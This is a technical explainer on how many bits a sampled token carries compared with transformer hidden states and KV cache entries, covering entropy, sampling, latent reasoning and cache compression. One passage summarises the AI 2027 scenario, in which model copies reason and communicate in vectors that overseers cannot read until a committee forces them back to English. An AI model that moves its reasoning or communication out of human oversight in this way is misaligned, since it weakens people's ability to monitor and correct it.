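# How much information a sampled token carries compared with a transformer's hidden states

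## What is compared when a token is set against a hidden state?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary, and adding it to the text. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. To produce each token, a transformer computes long vectors of numbers called hidden states. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while the hidden state that determines its probability commonly occupies tens of thousands of bits.

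Some researchers conclude from this gap that models would reason or cooperate better if they passed vectors instead of words. Whether they are right depends on what the vectors contain and what other information already passes from one step to the next.

### One token's path through a transformer

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "Thanks for all the" as an example. Software splits the phrase into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary, say 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number identifies a row in a table called the embedding matrix, and that row is the token's embedding, a vector of *d* numbers. The model's width, *d*, is the same at every layer. In the simplest designs, the model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

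The result is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer first runs an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and then a feedforward step, a small network that works on each position separately. Both steps add their results to the stream. A hidden state is the stream's vector at one position after a given layer. Small models have about 12 layers, while Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, has 126, and each of its hidden states contains 16,384 numbers. A hidden state mostly represents the current token in the lower layers and the next token near the top, because the model is trained to predict the next token.

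Attention is the only step in which positions exchange information. At each layer the model multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*, and divides by the square root of the key's length, *d*ₖ. A softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights summing to one, converts the results into weights for the values:

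αᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ)

outputᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i

The model passes this output through one more matrix and adds the result to the stream at *i*. A real layer runs many such operations in parallel (128 in Llama 3.1 405B).

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate attention with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The sentence could continue "was too tired" or "was too wide", so "it" could mean the chicken or the road. The vector at "it" can contain information from both earlier words, which a reader can't get from the token "it" alone.

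At the last position, the model multiplies the final hidden state by an unembedding matrix, often the transpose of the embedding table, to get one score for each entry in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The computation from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. Software then samples one token at random according to the probabilities, often after excluding the unlikely ones. That token becomes the newest input, and the model starts the next forward pass by looking up its embedding.

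Each new pass needs the keys and values of all earlier positions. These don't change as the text grows, because no position attends to later ones, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them. This store is the KV cache, and a cache entry is the part of it that belongs to one token position, across all layers. Jurafsky and Martin present the cache purely as a way to save computation. Emptying it and rerunning the model on the same tokens would produce the same vectors, apart from rounding.

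Later forward passes use both the sampled token and the key-value cache, which is much larger. Only the token can carry results from the upper layers back to the lower ones. At layer 10, for example, a new position can read the keys and values that earlier positions produced at layer 10, but nothing they computed at layer 60. The final hidden state produces no keys or values, so it can affect later passes only through the token.

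### Bits and entropy

One toss of a fair coin yields one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. A roll of a fair die has six equally likely outcomes and yields log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Entropy extends this to unequal odds. It is the average number of bits that one needs to say which of several possible outcomes occurred:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss, which is low because the result is usually heads. A die that shows six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time has an entropy of 2.16 bits per roll. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, so a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, on average. Real text is much more predictable, so its tokens carry less on average.

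The corresponding upper limit for a vector is its raw capacity, the number of bits it occupies in storage. Many models use 16-bit numbers, and a vector of 2,560 of them has a raw capacity of 40,960 bits.

### Where the comparison comes from

The most widely read version of the argument is probably in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own AI research. In March 2027 in the story, OpenBrain gives its model "neuralese recurrence and memory", which lets it reason in vectors instead of text. According to a technical note, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains 16.6 bits, about the size of one 16-bit number, while a residual stream contains thousands of such numbers. Feeding the stream back to the early layers would mean "potentially transmitting over 1,000 times more information". The ratio is roughly the width of the model, because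 a token contains about as many bits as one number in the stream.

The note acknowledges that attention lets later passes see earlier activations, and it places the bottleneck on the path from late layers to early ones. It does not claim a thousandfold gain. The scenario's writers guessed that leading companies had not yet adopted fed-back vectors because they improved performance too little to justify less efficient training. A model can train on every position of a known sentence in parallel when it uses ordinary text, but with fed-back vectors each position has to wait for the vector from the one before.

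*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a forum post from the research group Aether, quotes the scenario's figures but leaves out the point about attention. It says information is lost twice before the next forward pass, first when the model compresses the residual stream into a distribution over tokens, and again when sampling reduces that distribution to a single token. Nearly all of the loss between the final vector and the token comes from sampling. In Llama 3.1 405B, the unembedding turns the final vector's 16,384 numbers into about 128,000 scores, and someone who had all the resulting probabilities in exact arithmetic could in general solve for the vector, apart from its overall scale.

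In July 2025 the argument got its most quotable numbers. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, open with a diagram that sets about 15 bits for a token against 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 16-bit numbers, and they call the difference a bandwidth gap of roughly 2,700 times. (Fifteen bits corresponds to a vocabulary of about 33,000. With 100,000 tokens the ratio would be nearer 2,500.)

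*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) applies the argument to messages between models and states the limit on the token more exactly. It uses mutual information, the number of bits that the sampled token reveals about the hidden state behind it. This cannot exceed the token's entropy, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 15 to 17 bits. The paper's figure for the vector is less exact. Liu assumes at least 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each and puts the raw capacity at over 40,000 bits, but 4,096 times 32 is 131,072. The lower figure fits the smaller vector in the survey by Zhu and colleagues. Liu's overall factor of 1,000 to 10,000 still holds after the correction. The error also points to a weakness in the measure, because a vector's raw capacity doubles when software stores it in 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, even if every entry keeps exactly the same value.

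The comparison also depends on how many tokens one vector replaces. Liu concedes that a message of several tokens can carry more information than a single token. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes this in its comparison. Suppose a written solution has *T* steps of *n* tokens each. The text can then convey at most *T* × *n* × log₂|V| bits about the reasoning behind it, where |V| is the vocabulary size. If one vector of *d* numbers replaces each step, the maximum becomes *T* × *d* × B bits, where B is the number of *reliable* bits per number after rounding and noise.

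The paper then remarks that *d* × B can far exceed log₂|V|, which compares one vector with one token. By the paper's own derivation, the vector should be compared with all the tokens in a step. If a step takes 20 tokens, the text can hold up to 332 bits, and the ratio for the survey's 40,960-bit vector falls from about 2,700 to about 120. The vector still holds more than the text can if each of its 2,560 numbers holds more than 0.13 reliable bits. That is a low threshold, but meeting it wouldn't show that a model puts anything relevant into those bits.

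### One model reasoning, or two models communicating

The gap is supposed to matter in two settings. One is a single model continuing its own reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess reasoning, describes how the model computes a hidden state at each token of this chain, collapses it into a word, and then has to read the word back in. If the hidden state represented several plausible next steps, or doubt about which was right, decoding discards that information. Latent reasoning skips the collapse. In Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2024, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input in place of a token's embedding, which is possible because the two vectors have the same width.

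Zhu and colleagues write the difference as a single missing operation:

with tokens: yₜ₊₁ = Decode(Transform(xₜ, Sₜ))

with vectors: zₜ₊₁ = Transform(zₜ, Sₜ)

Here S is the stored context, which in an ordinary transformer is the KV cache. It appears in both lines because a model that reasons in text keeps its cache just as a latent reasoner does. The ratio of 2,700 therefore describes only the item that differs between them, not everything that reaches the next step.

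In the other setting, one AI instance informs another. A latent message is a hidden state or part of a KV cache that a sender passes to a receiver in place of text. *AI 2027* also depicts this setting. In one of its two endings, half a million copies of a model share a memory bank, which the company locks after its oversight committee votes to slow down. The copies lose their "telepathic" communication and have to write to each other in English on Slack. Unlike a model continuing its own work, a receiver starts without the sender's cache. Unless it processes the same text or is given the cache, it has only the words of the message. The case for sending vectors therefore looks stronger here at first sight, though copies of one model that have the same text may be an exception.

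Liu distinguishes between latent messages sent to improve how models work together and caches sent so that a second model need not process a document the first has already processed. Such a cache transfer may move millions of bits and save a good deal of time, yet give the receiver no information it could not have got from the document.

### What the ratio leaves open

The figures of forty thousand bits for a hidden state and fifteen for a token measure how much each can hold. People tend to answer two other questions with the same figures by default, but those questions need their own answers.

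One measure is the entropy of the hidden states that actually occur, which can't be determined from their size in bits alone. A 40,960-bit memory that only ever holds one of two patterns carries at most one bit of information. Hidden states vary far more than that, but a trained network computes them from text by a fixed rule, so most of the possible 40,960-bit patterns may never occur.

The other quantity is usable information, the improvement in prediction that a reader with limited computing power can get from a message. An encrypted letter contains its whole message, but a recipient without the key or unlimited time to break the code learns nothing from it. Usable information therefore depends on the reader as much as on the vector. A transformer's first layer was trained on token embeddings, so it may not be able to use much of the information in a final hidden state, even one of the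 right width. The number of bits that a particular reader recovers in an experiment is a measured capacity, which may be far below the raw capacity and may still include bits that no task needs.

The strongest doubt about the headline ratio is whether the extra information in a hidden state is useful. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* raises the objection that the vocabulary may already divide the space of vectors into the bins that matter, which would make the discarded information superfluous. The bottleneck might even help, because early layers could specialise in basic processing such as syntax instead of dealing with everything that had accumulated at the previous position. The post replies, paraphrasing a report by the researcher Eric Drexler, that tokens stand for human mouth noises, and it would be strange if those were the best possible language for machines that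 can work with expressive vectors. It adds that the size of the loss makes this even stranger. But that size is a difference in raw capacity, and it would be just as large if the bins were exactly right.

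## How many bits does a sampled token carry?

A token could carry up to about 17 bits, but researchers measured an average of less than one bit per token in small open reasoning models.

### The limit set by the vocabulary

For a vocabulary of V tokens, the limit is log₂ V. It follows from the definition of entropy as the average of log₂(1/p). Because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average:

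H = Σ p log₂(1/p) ≤ log₂ Σ (p × 1/p) = log₂ V

The two sides are equal only when every token has probability 1/V.

| Model | Tokens in the vocabulary | Limit (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 15.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 100,278 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3 | about 128,000 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3 | about 152,000 | 17.2 |
| gpt-oss | about 201,000 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 | about 262,000 | 18.0 |

Gemma 3's vocabulary is five times the size of GPT-2's, but the maximum information per token is only 2.4 bits higher, since each doubling of the vocabulary adds one bit. A larger vocabulary therefore does little to close the gap with a hidden state, which is a vector of thousands of numbers.

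### How predictable text is

A token's surprisal is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, a one-in-a-thousand token has about 10 bits, and a one-in-a-million token has about 20. This last figure can exceed the limit in the table because that limit applies to the average surprisal.

The average surprisal of a real text is the model's cross-entropy on that text. It is also the number of bits per token that a compression program would need if it used the model's predictions. Since a better model could lower it, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy of the text itself. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

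Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, gives 10 to 20 as the typical perplexity of fluent English, or 3.3 to 4.3 bits per token. That range suits older models. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, ran several models over the same written solutions to grade-school maths problems and calculated the entropy of each model's prediction at every token. GPT-2 averaged 4.2 bits, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, averaged 0.7. Some of the difference may have little to do with skill at English, because the models split text into tokens differently and Qwen may have seen many similar solutions in training.

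The entropy of a model's prediction measures how uncertain the model is before the next token appears, while surprisal depends on which token follows. Their averages are equal if the model's probabilities are accurate. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) compared them on web text and found close agreement at long context lengths for three of four models. The exception was Qwen3 8B, whose entropy was systematically lower than its surprisal. Entropy figures for an overconfident model like this may make text look more predictable than it is.

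Scheibner and colleagues also found that web text keeps getting more predictable as the model sees more of it, up to at least 10,000 characters. About half of the decline in entropy came from a growing group of tokens that the model could predict almost perfectly. The rest came from a slow drop in the entropy of the other tokens.

### Reasoning models: mostly certain, with some real choices

This split is much sharper in the text that reasoning models write when they reason through a problem. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while working on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, 0.672 equals 0.97 bits,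 slightly less than the entropy of a fair coin toss.

The most predictable tokens were word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The least predictable were words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which link one step to the next or start a new one. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 45.9 million tokens from three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

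Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks and tested whether they matter more than the rest. They varied the temperature, which controls how random sampling is, separately for the two groups. Lowering the temperature at the forks hurt accuracy more than lowering it at other tokens. Raising it at other tokens could produce nonsense, but raising it at the forks did far less harm.

They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, but let the model learn from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-8B did about as well as with training on all tokens, and Qwen3-32B scored 11 points higher on AIME 2025. Training on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

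This is good evidence that, in mathematics, many of the important choices fall among the high-entropy tokens, but it doesn't show that each of these tokens is a choice between lines of reasoning. According to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether high entropy marks such choices or only model uncertainty.

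Papamichalis and Ruane divide each token's entropy among the choice of whether to write a connective or formatting token, the choice of which one, and the choice of content if the model writes neither. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's reasoning) averaged 0.81 bits per token on grade-school problems and 0.65 bits on harder ones. Content accounted for 62% of the entropy on the grade-school problems, or about half a bit per token.

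### What temperature and top-p do

Before sampling, software divides the model's scores by the temperature T and then applies the softmax. Raising the temperature shifts probability from the leading tokens to the others, which increases the entropy. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens, for which the maximum entropy is 2 bits. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, the distribution has an entropy of 0.69 bits at T = 0.5, 1.39 bits at T = 1 and 1.78 bits at T = 2.

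Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, this removes the fourth toy token and lowers the entropy from 1.39 to 1.28 bits.

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) gives the limits of the entropy for a full vocabulary. As the temperature T approaches zero, the entropy also approaches zero, provided a single token has the highest score. As T grows without bound, the entropy approaches log₂ V. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the entropy of a single prediction never falls as T rises.

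However, raising the temperature can lower the entropy of a whole text. Their counterexample is a two-token text in which one first token leads to a nearly even choice of second token and the other leads to a nearly certain one. At some temperatures, a further increase makes the model pick the first token with the predictable continuation more often, which lowers the total entropy. Whether this matters for real language models is an open question.

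Common sampling settings reduce the information per token to well below one bit. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures a branching factor, the number of equally likely options that would give the same average entropy. For two Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, answering science and mathematics questions at T = 0.6 and p = 0.9, the branching factor was 1.23, or 0.30 bits per token. In some cases, the tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant also cut the branching factor at the start of a response from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits to 0.26.

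Published entropies are hard to compare because they don't always describe the distribution the tokens were sampled from. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* points out that common software returns probabilities calculated at T = 1 even when it samples at another temperature.

High temperatures can bring the information in a token close to its limit, but the extra bits are of little use. *p-less Sampling* (2025) reports a test of Llama-3-70B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with top-p at 0.9. Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 increased the average entropy more than sixtyfold and the average number of tokens that passed the top-p filter from about 1.3 to 74,000. Accuracy fell from 39.5% to 6.5%.

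### Information about the state, and chance

Entropy counts every kind of unpredictability, including the randomness that sampling adds. Liu's upper bound on what a token reveals about the hidden state uses the token's whole entropy. The exact amount is smaller:

I(h; y) = H(y) − H(y|h)

Here h is the hidden state and y is the sampled token. H(y) is a reader's uncertainty about the token before seeing it. H(y|h) is the uncertainty left if the reader knows the hidden state, and it comes entirely from sampling the token at random.

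Suppose a model is in one of two states, A or B, and a reader considers them equally likely. The model produces token x with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.1 in state B, and otherwise produces token z. Overall, x and z are equally likely, so the token has 1 bit of entropy. If the reader knew the state, the token would still have 0.47 bits of entropy, because one token has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. The token therefore carries 0.53 bits about the state, and the other 0.47 bits come from random sampling.

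If the software always took the most likely token, x would always mean A and z would mean B, so the token would carry the full bit about the state. But less randomness doesn't always help. If the two states gave x with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the software would pick x in both cases and the reader would learn nothing about the state. A sampled token would carry about 0.09 bits.

The measurements on reasoning models above are all of H(y|h), the chance part. Each starts from a particular text, which determines the hidden state and with it the probabilities of the next token. A reader with the same text and the same model could compute the hidden state without seeing the new token, so the token would add nothing to what that reader knows about it. (The same dependence on the text lets Magarshak use a token's entropy as a bound on the new information in its cache entry.)

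To a reader without the text, many more tokens seem possible, so H(y) is much larger. If it were 8 bits and the chance part 0.8, the token would carry 7.2 bits about the hidden state. An average of 0.8 bits per token thus means that sampling adds little noise, and such a reader can still learn much more than 0.8 bits about the model's state from a token.

The random part of a token's information can still matter for what follows. In the small distilled model, Papamichalis and Ruane estimate that the choice of connective carries 1.16 bits about the first content token after it. The hidden state used to predict the connective can't contain the result of that choice, because the software draws the token only after the model has computed the state. The token therefore adds information about which of the possible continuations the model will follow.

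### A limit per step, not on the total

The vocabulary limit applies to each token, so a message's capacity grows with its length. A thousand tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary can hold up to about 17,000 bits, and about 2,400 tokens could match the raw capacity of the 40,960-bit vector in the survey by Zhu and colleagues. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) states the general rule that if an AI agent keeps its memory as text of at most B tokens, that memory can hold at most (B + 1) × log₂ V bits, where V is the vocabulary size. The extra one allows for memories shorter than the maximum.

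The entropy of real text adds up in the same way, as long as each token's entropy is calculated given the tokens before it. At 0.81 bits per token, a thousand tokens of reasoning carry 810 bits, the same entropy as a choice among about 10²⁴⁴ equally likely texts.

A model that needs to pass 100 bits of intermediate results to its later steps can't fit them into one token, but it could fit them into six if it had learned to encode them that way. Each extra token requires another forward pass, so a token's limited capacity slows the model down. How much this matters depends on how often a model needs to pass on more from one step than a few tokens can hold.

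### Why text uses more tokens than it needs

In practice a model would need far more than six tokens to write out 100 bits, because ordinary language is redundant. Guo and Guo measured this redundancy with simulated logs of permissions that services receive and lose over time. To decide whether a service may act now, an agent needs only the current state, such as the latest valid decision for each service and resource. By their calculation, a memory needs about 110 to 281 bits to answer every possible question about that state. Each component of the state took about 19.5 tokens to write in English. That many tokens from the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models they tested, could hold about 335 bits, more than the entire state requires.

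A compact code with entries such as "kestrel>ledger:G2", supplied with a legend, shortened the description to about 10.5 tokens per component, but the models read it less well. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.71 to 0.85 with the complete state in compact form, and 0.86 to 0.98 with the English version when it fitted in the available space. (The score averages accuracy on requests to approve and requests to deny, so guessing gives 0.5.) The extra words in the English version added no information about the state, but they helped the model use it.

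Something similar happens when researchers cut tokens out of a model's own reasoning. Papamichalis and Ruane had the small distilled model solve grade-school problems, removed the final boxed answer, kept half of the remaining tokens and asked the model to answer from those. The model got 20% right when they kept the tokens with the highest surprisal, 39% when they kept individual tokens at random, and 62% when they kept a random unbroken passage of the same length. With the full reasoning, it got 76% right.

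Many passages still stated the answer elsewhere, which inflated these scores. After the researchers deleted those statements and the last sentence, the scores were 8%, 12% and 41%, and the full reasoning also scored 41%. So the tokens that carried the most bits by the usual measure were the least useful on their own. Neither experiment trained its models to read the shortened text, and a model that learned a denser code might need less of this redundancy.

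## How large is a hidden state, and how much of it can be compressed away?

A hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers occupies 65,536 bits, and the cache entry for the same token can occupy more than a million. Researchers have shrunk cache entries to a twentieth of their size, and in one small model to less than a fiftieth, with little effect on most test scores. The compressed entries still occupied well over a thousand bits per token.

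### Raw sizes

In Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, a hidden state has a raw capacity of 2,560 × 16 = 40,960 bits. In Llama 3.1 8B it is 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits.

A cache entry covers every layer:

bits per cache entry = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bits per number

A layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Several heads often share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemma 3-4B, which has 34 layers with 4 KV heads of 256 dimensions each. At two bytes per number, its cache entry for one token takes 2 × 34 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 139,264 bytes, or 1.1 million bits, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. One hidden state takes 5,120 bytes, so the cache entry is 27 times as large.

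The entry is 27 times as large only because it covers 34 layers, and it doesn't necessarily contain 27 times as much information. In Gemma, each layer computes 2,048 numbers of keys and values from the 2,560 numbers in its hidden state, using fixed matrices and, for the keys, a rotation that encodes the position. A layer's share of the cache therefore can't contain anything that its hidden state lacks. The hidden states at different layers also share information, since each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

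The table compares these sizes with a limit of 17 bits per token. The models' own limits are within about a bit of that.

| Model | Hidden state (bits) | Multiple of a token's limit | Cache entry (bits) | Multiple of a token's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,384 | 960 | 917,504 | 54,000 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 40,960 | 2,400 | 1,114,112 | 66,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65,536 | 3,900 | 1,048,576 | 62,000 |
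| Llama 3.3 70B | 131,072 | 7,700 | 2,621,440 | 154,000 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 32,768 | 1,900 | 98,304 | 5,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | – | – | 7,120 | 420 |

The size of a cache entry depends more on a model's design than on its capability. The tiny Qwen3-0.6B has an entry nearly as large as that of Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3.5-2B has a much smaller one because only 6 of its 24 layers keep a cache. The other 18 summarise the text in a memory of fixed size.

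The Chinese company DeepSeek has worked on shrinking the cache for several generations of models. DeepSeek-V2 introduced latent attention, which stores a short vector and expands it into keys and values when the model needs them. Qasim and colleagues put the saving at 93.3%. The next big step, which the company describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), was to merge the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. V4.1-Flash, a current open-weight model, also shares entries between layers and stores their numbers in 4 bits. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it needs 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than the company's first model. That is about a ninth of a single 4,096-number hidden state in 16-bit form. (The figure leaves out a separate cache for the most recent tokens, which doesn't grow with the text.)

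DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash with about a quarter of the cache. This shows that a strong model can work with a cache entry of a few thousand bits if it learns to do so in training. But V4.1-Flash also has about twice as many parameters, which could have made up for any performance lost to the smaller cache.

DeepSeek-V4 carries several parallel residual vectors per position instead of one, so the raw capacity of the stream is several times higher. Each layer still reads a single vector of ordinary width, mixed from the parallel ones.

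### How the tolerated error sets the number of bits

A number with unlimited precision could carry unlimited information. What limits it in practice is noise, which here means anything that makes nearby values indistinguishable to the reader, such as rounding. If the signal has variance S and independent, bell-shaped noise has variance N, the most that one number can carry is

½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

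With a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, each coordinate can carry ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits, as much as a choice among four clearly separate values. A vector of 4,096 independent coordinates could carry 8,192 bits, an eighth of its raw capacity. If the vectors varied along only 100 independent directions, they could carry 200 bits, about the most that 12 tokens can carry.

*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar product, the number of effective coordinates times log₂ of the number of distinguishable values per coordinate. With four values per coordinate, nine effective coordinates would match the 18-bit limit of a Gemma token. A vector can therefore lose nearly all of its raw capacity and still hold more information than a token.

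The same formula, used in reverse, gives a limit on compression. Storing a normally distributed number with an average squared error equal to a fraction ε of its variance takes at least ½ log₂(1/ε) bits. That is 2 bits for ε = 1/16 and 4 bits for ε = 1/256, so each extra bit can cut the error to a quarter. A vector of 4,096 independent numbers of this kind needs at least 8,192 bits at the first error level and 16,384 at the second. The amount of information in the vector therefore depends on how much error one accepts.

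*RDKV* (2026) measures this trade-off on real caches. For the keys of Llama 3.1 8B, the squared error was 15% of the original size at 2 bits per number, 0.6% at 4 bits and 0.002% at 8 bits. For the values, it was 31%, 1.4% and 0.005%. According to *RateQuant* (2026), each extra bit divides the error by 3.6 to 5.3, depending on the rounding method.

However, errors of the same size can do different amounts of harm. An error in a key changes how much attention the model gives each token, while an error in a value changes only the information it takes from that token. According to *UltraQuant* (2026), this is why most methods treat keys and values differently. When *RateQuant* divided an average of 2.5 bits per number between them, it gave keys 2.85 bits and values 2.15. Researchers have to compress the cache and test the model to find out how much error is acceptable.

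### Rounding each number

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits by rounding each one to one of a few permitted values. With 3 bits there are eight such values. The main difficulty is outliers, dimensions whose numbers are regularly much larger than the rest. Suppose most numbers lie between −1 and 1 but one reaches 30. Four evenly spaced values from −30 to 30 would be −30, −10, 10 and 30, so every small number would be rounded to −10 or 10.

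*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rotating each vector at random before rounding. The rotation preserves lengths and dot products but spreads a large value over all the coordinates. The coordinates then follow nearly the same bell curve and are almost independent, so one set of rounding levels suits them all. The paper proves that with *b* bits per number, no method can guarantee an average squared error below 4⁻ᵇ for every vector of length one. Its method comes within a factor of about 2.7 of this bound, equivalent to about 0.7 extra bits per number.

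They tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on LongBench, a set of tasks such as answering questions about long documents and summarising them. The average score was 50.06 with both the full cache and 3.5 bits per number, and 49.44 with 2.5 bits. The two compressed versions reduce the cache entry from about a million bits to 229,000 and 164,000. Even after the rotation, they gave outlier dimensions extra precision. The 2.5-bit version used 3 bits for 32 of every 128 dimensions and 2 bits for the others.

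TurboQuant's theorem gives the lowest possible error for each number of bits, and its hardest cases are vectors with no pattern that a compressor could exploit. Magarshak takes this bound to mean that a vector compressed on its own needs about 3 bits per number, but the theorem sets no such minimum.

Later work also suggests that the practical results are less reliable than they appear. *AnchorKV* (2026) describes an implementation that left the first two and last two layers unquantized to match the reported scores, which lowers the compression. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) reports that TurboQuant was less robust than other methods and attributes this to small, systematic errors across all tokens.

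Other researchers have gone below 2.5 bits per number. *KVarN* (2026) reports almost no loss at 2.3 bits on tests that include competition mathematics, where the model writes long solutions and errors in the cache can build up. The method corrects the scale of each token's vectors, which had caused the most damaging errors. *HyperQuant* (Domb, Sackstein and Solberg, 2026) instead measured perplexity, which rose by 7.4% at 2 bits in a test with Qwen2.5-7B and by 26.9% at 1.7 bits in a separate test.

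Studies differ on how few bits are safe. *Faithfulness Is Not Free* (2026) cites one that found almost no loss at 2 bits, another that put the safe minimum at 4 bits for Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning tasks, and a third in which going below 4 bits reduced accuracy by up to 59% on tasks with long texts.

### Using correlations between the numbers

Better rounding alone can't save much more. For independent numbers at high precision, Domb and colleagues give the gap between simple rounding and the theoretical optimum as 1.53 decibels, or about a quarter of a bit per number. Larger savings have to come from correlations, which let a compressor predict some numbers from others.

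Cheong, Son and Yoo (2026) found in *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* that some pairs of key dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B are strongly correlated while others are nearly independent. Their method, TaSQ, groups correlated dimensions and replaces each group of numbers with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. For example, with a codebook of 1,024 entries and groups of eight numbers, each group takes 10 bits, or 1.25 bits per number.

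At about that rate, Llama 3.1 8B's average over six general tests fell from 63.9 to 59.2. The drop varied widely between tasks. A reasoning version of Qwen3-4B fell from 74.4% to 56.7% on AIME 2025, but its score on SciBench, a set of science problems, hardly changed.

*KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (Staniszewski and Łańcucki, 2025) looks for correlations across the whole model. Its method, KVTC, resembles JPEG image compression. For each token, KVTC undoes the rotation that encodes position in the keys, then combines the keys from all heads and layers into one long vector. It combines the values into another. Principal component analysis, run once on sample texts, finds the directions along which these vectors vary most. KVTC then describes each vector by its position along these directions, using more bits for directions with more variation and none for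 many of the rest. Finally, a general-purpose algorithm of the kind used in zip files shrinks the result by a further factor of about 1.23.

Many heads seem to contain partly the same information in different coordinates, so there is a good deal of redundancy to remove. The keys of different heads look unrelated at first, with an average cosine similarity usually below 0.2, but rotating one head's keys to match another's as closely as possible raised the similarity substantially.

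KVTC compressed the cache about 20 times, to 0.8 bits per number, which leaves about 52,000 bits per token for Llama 3.1 8B. Three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters stayed within one point of their original scores on all five tests. Scores fell more on harder tasks. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 36.7% to 31.6% at about the same compression.

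The number of bits needed depends heavily on the task. At the highest setting, a nominal 64 times compression, MN-Minitron 8B lost only 1.3 points on grade-school maths, but its score for looking up one entry in a long list fell from 99.8% to 59.5%. The maths problems are short and the model can often solve them without exact details of earlier text, whereas the lookup test depends on those details.

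*DCKV* (Maximov, Merkelov and colleagues, 2026) learns to use as few bits as possible while keeping the model's next-token probabilities close to the originals, whereas KVTC minimises the error in the vectors themselves. On Qwen3.5-2B, DCKV shrank a cache entry from 12,288 bytes to 214, or about 1,700 bits, and the model lost 0.6 points on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts. The loss was 1.7 points at 113 bytes and 4.6 points at 74 bytes. For the same RULER score, DCKV needed 72% fewer bytes than KVTC. Much of what KVTC stores therefore seems to be detail that hardly affects the output.

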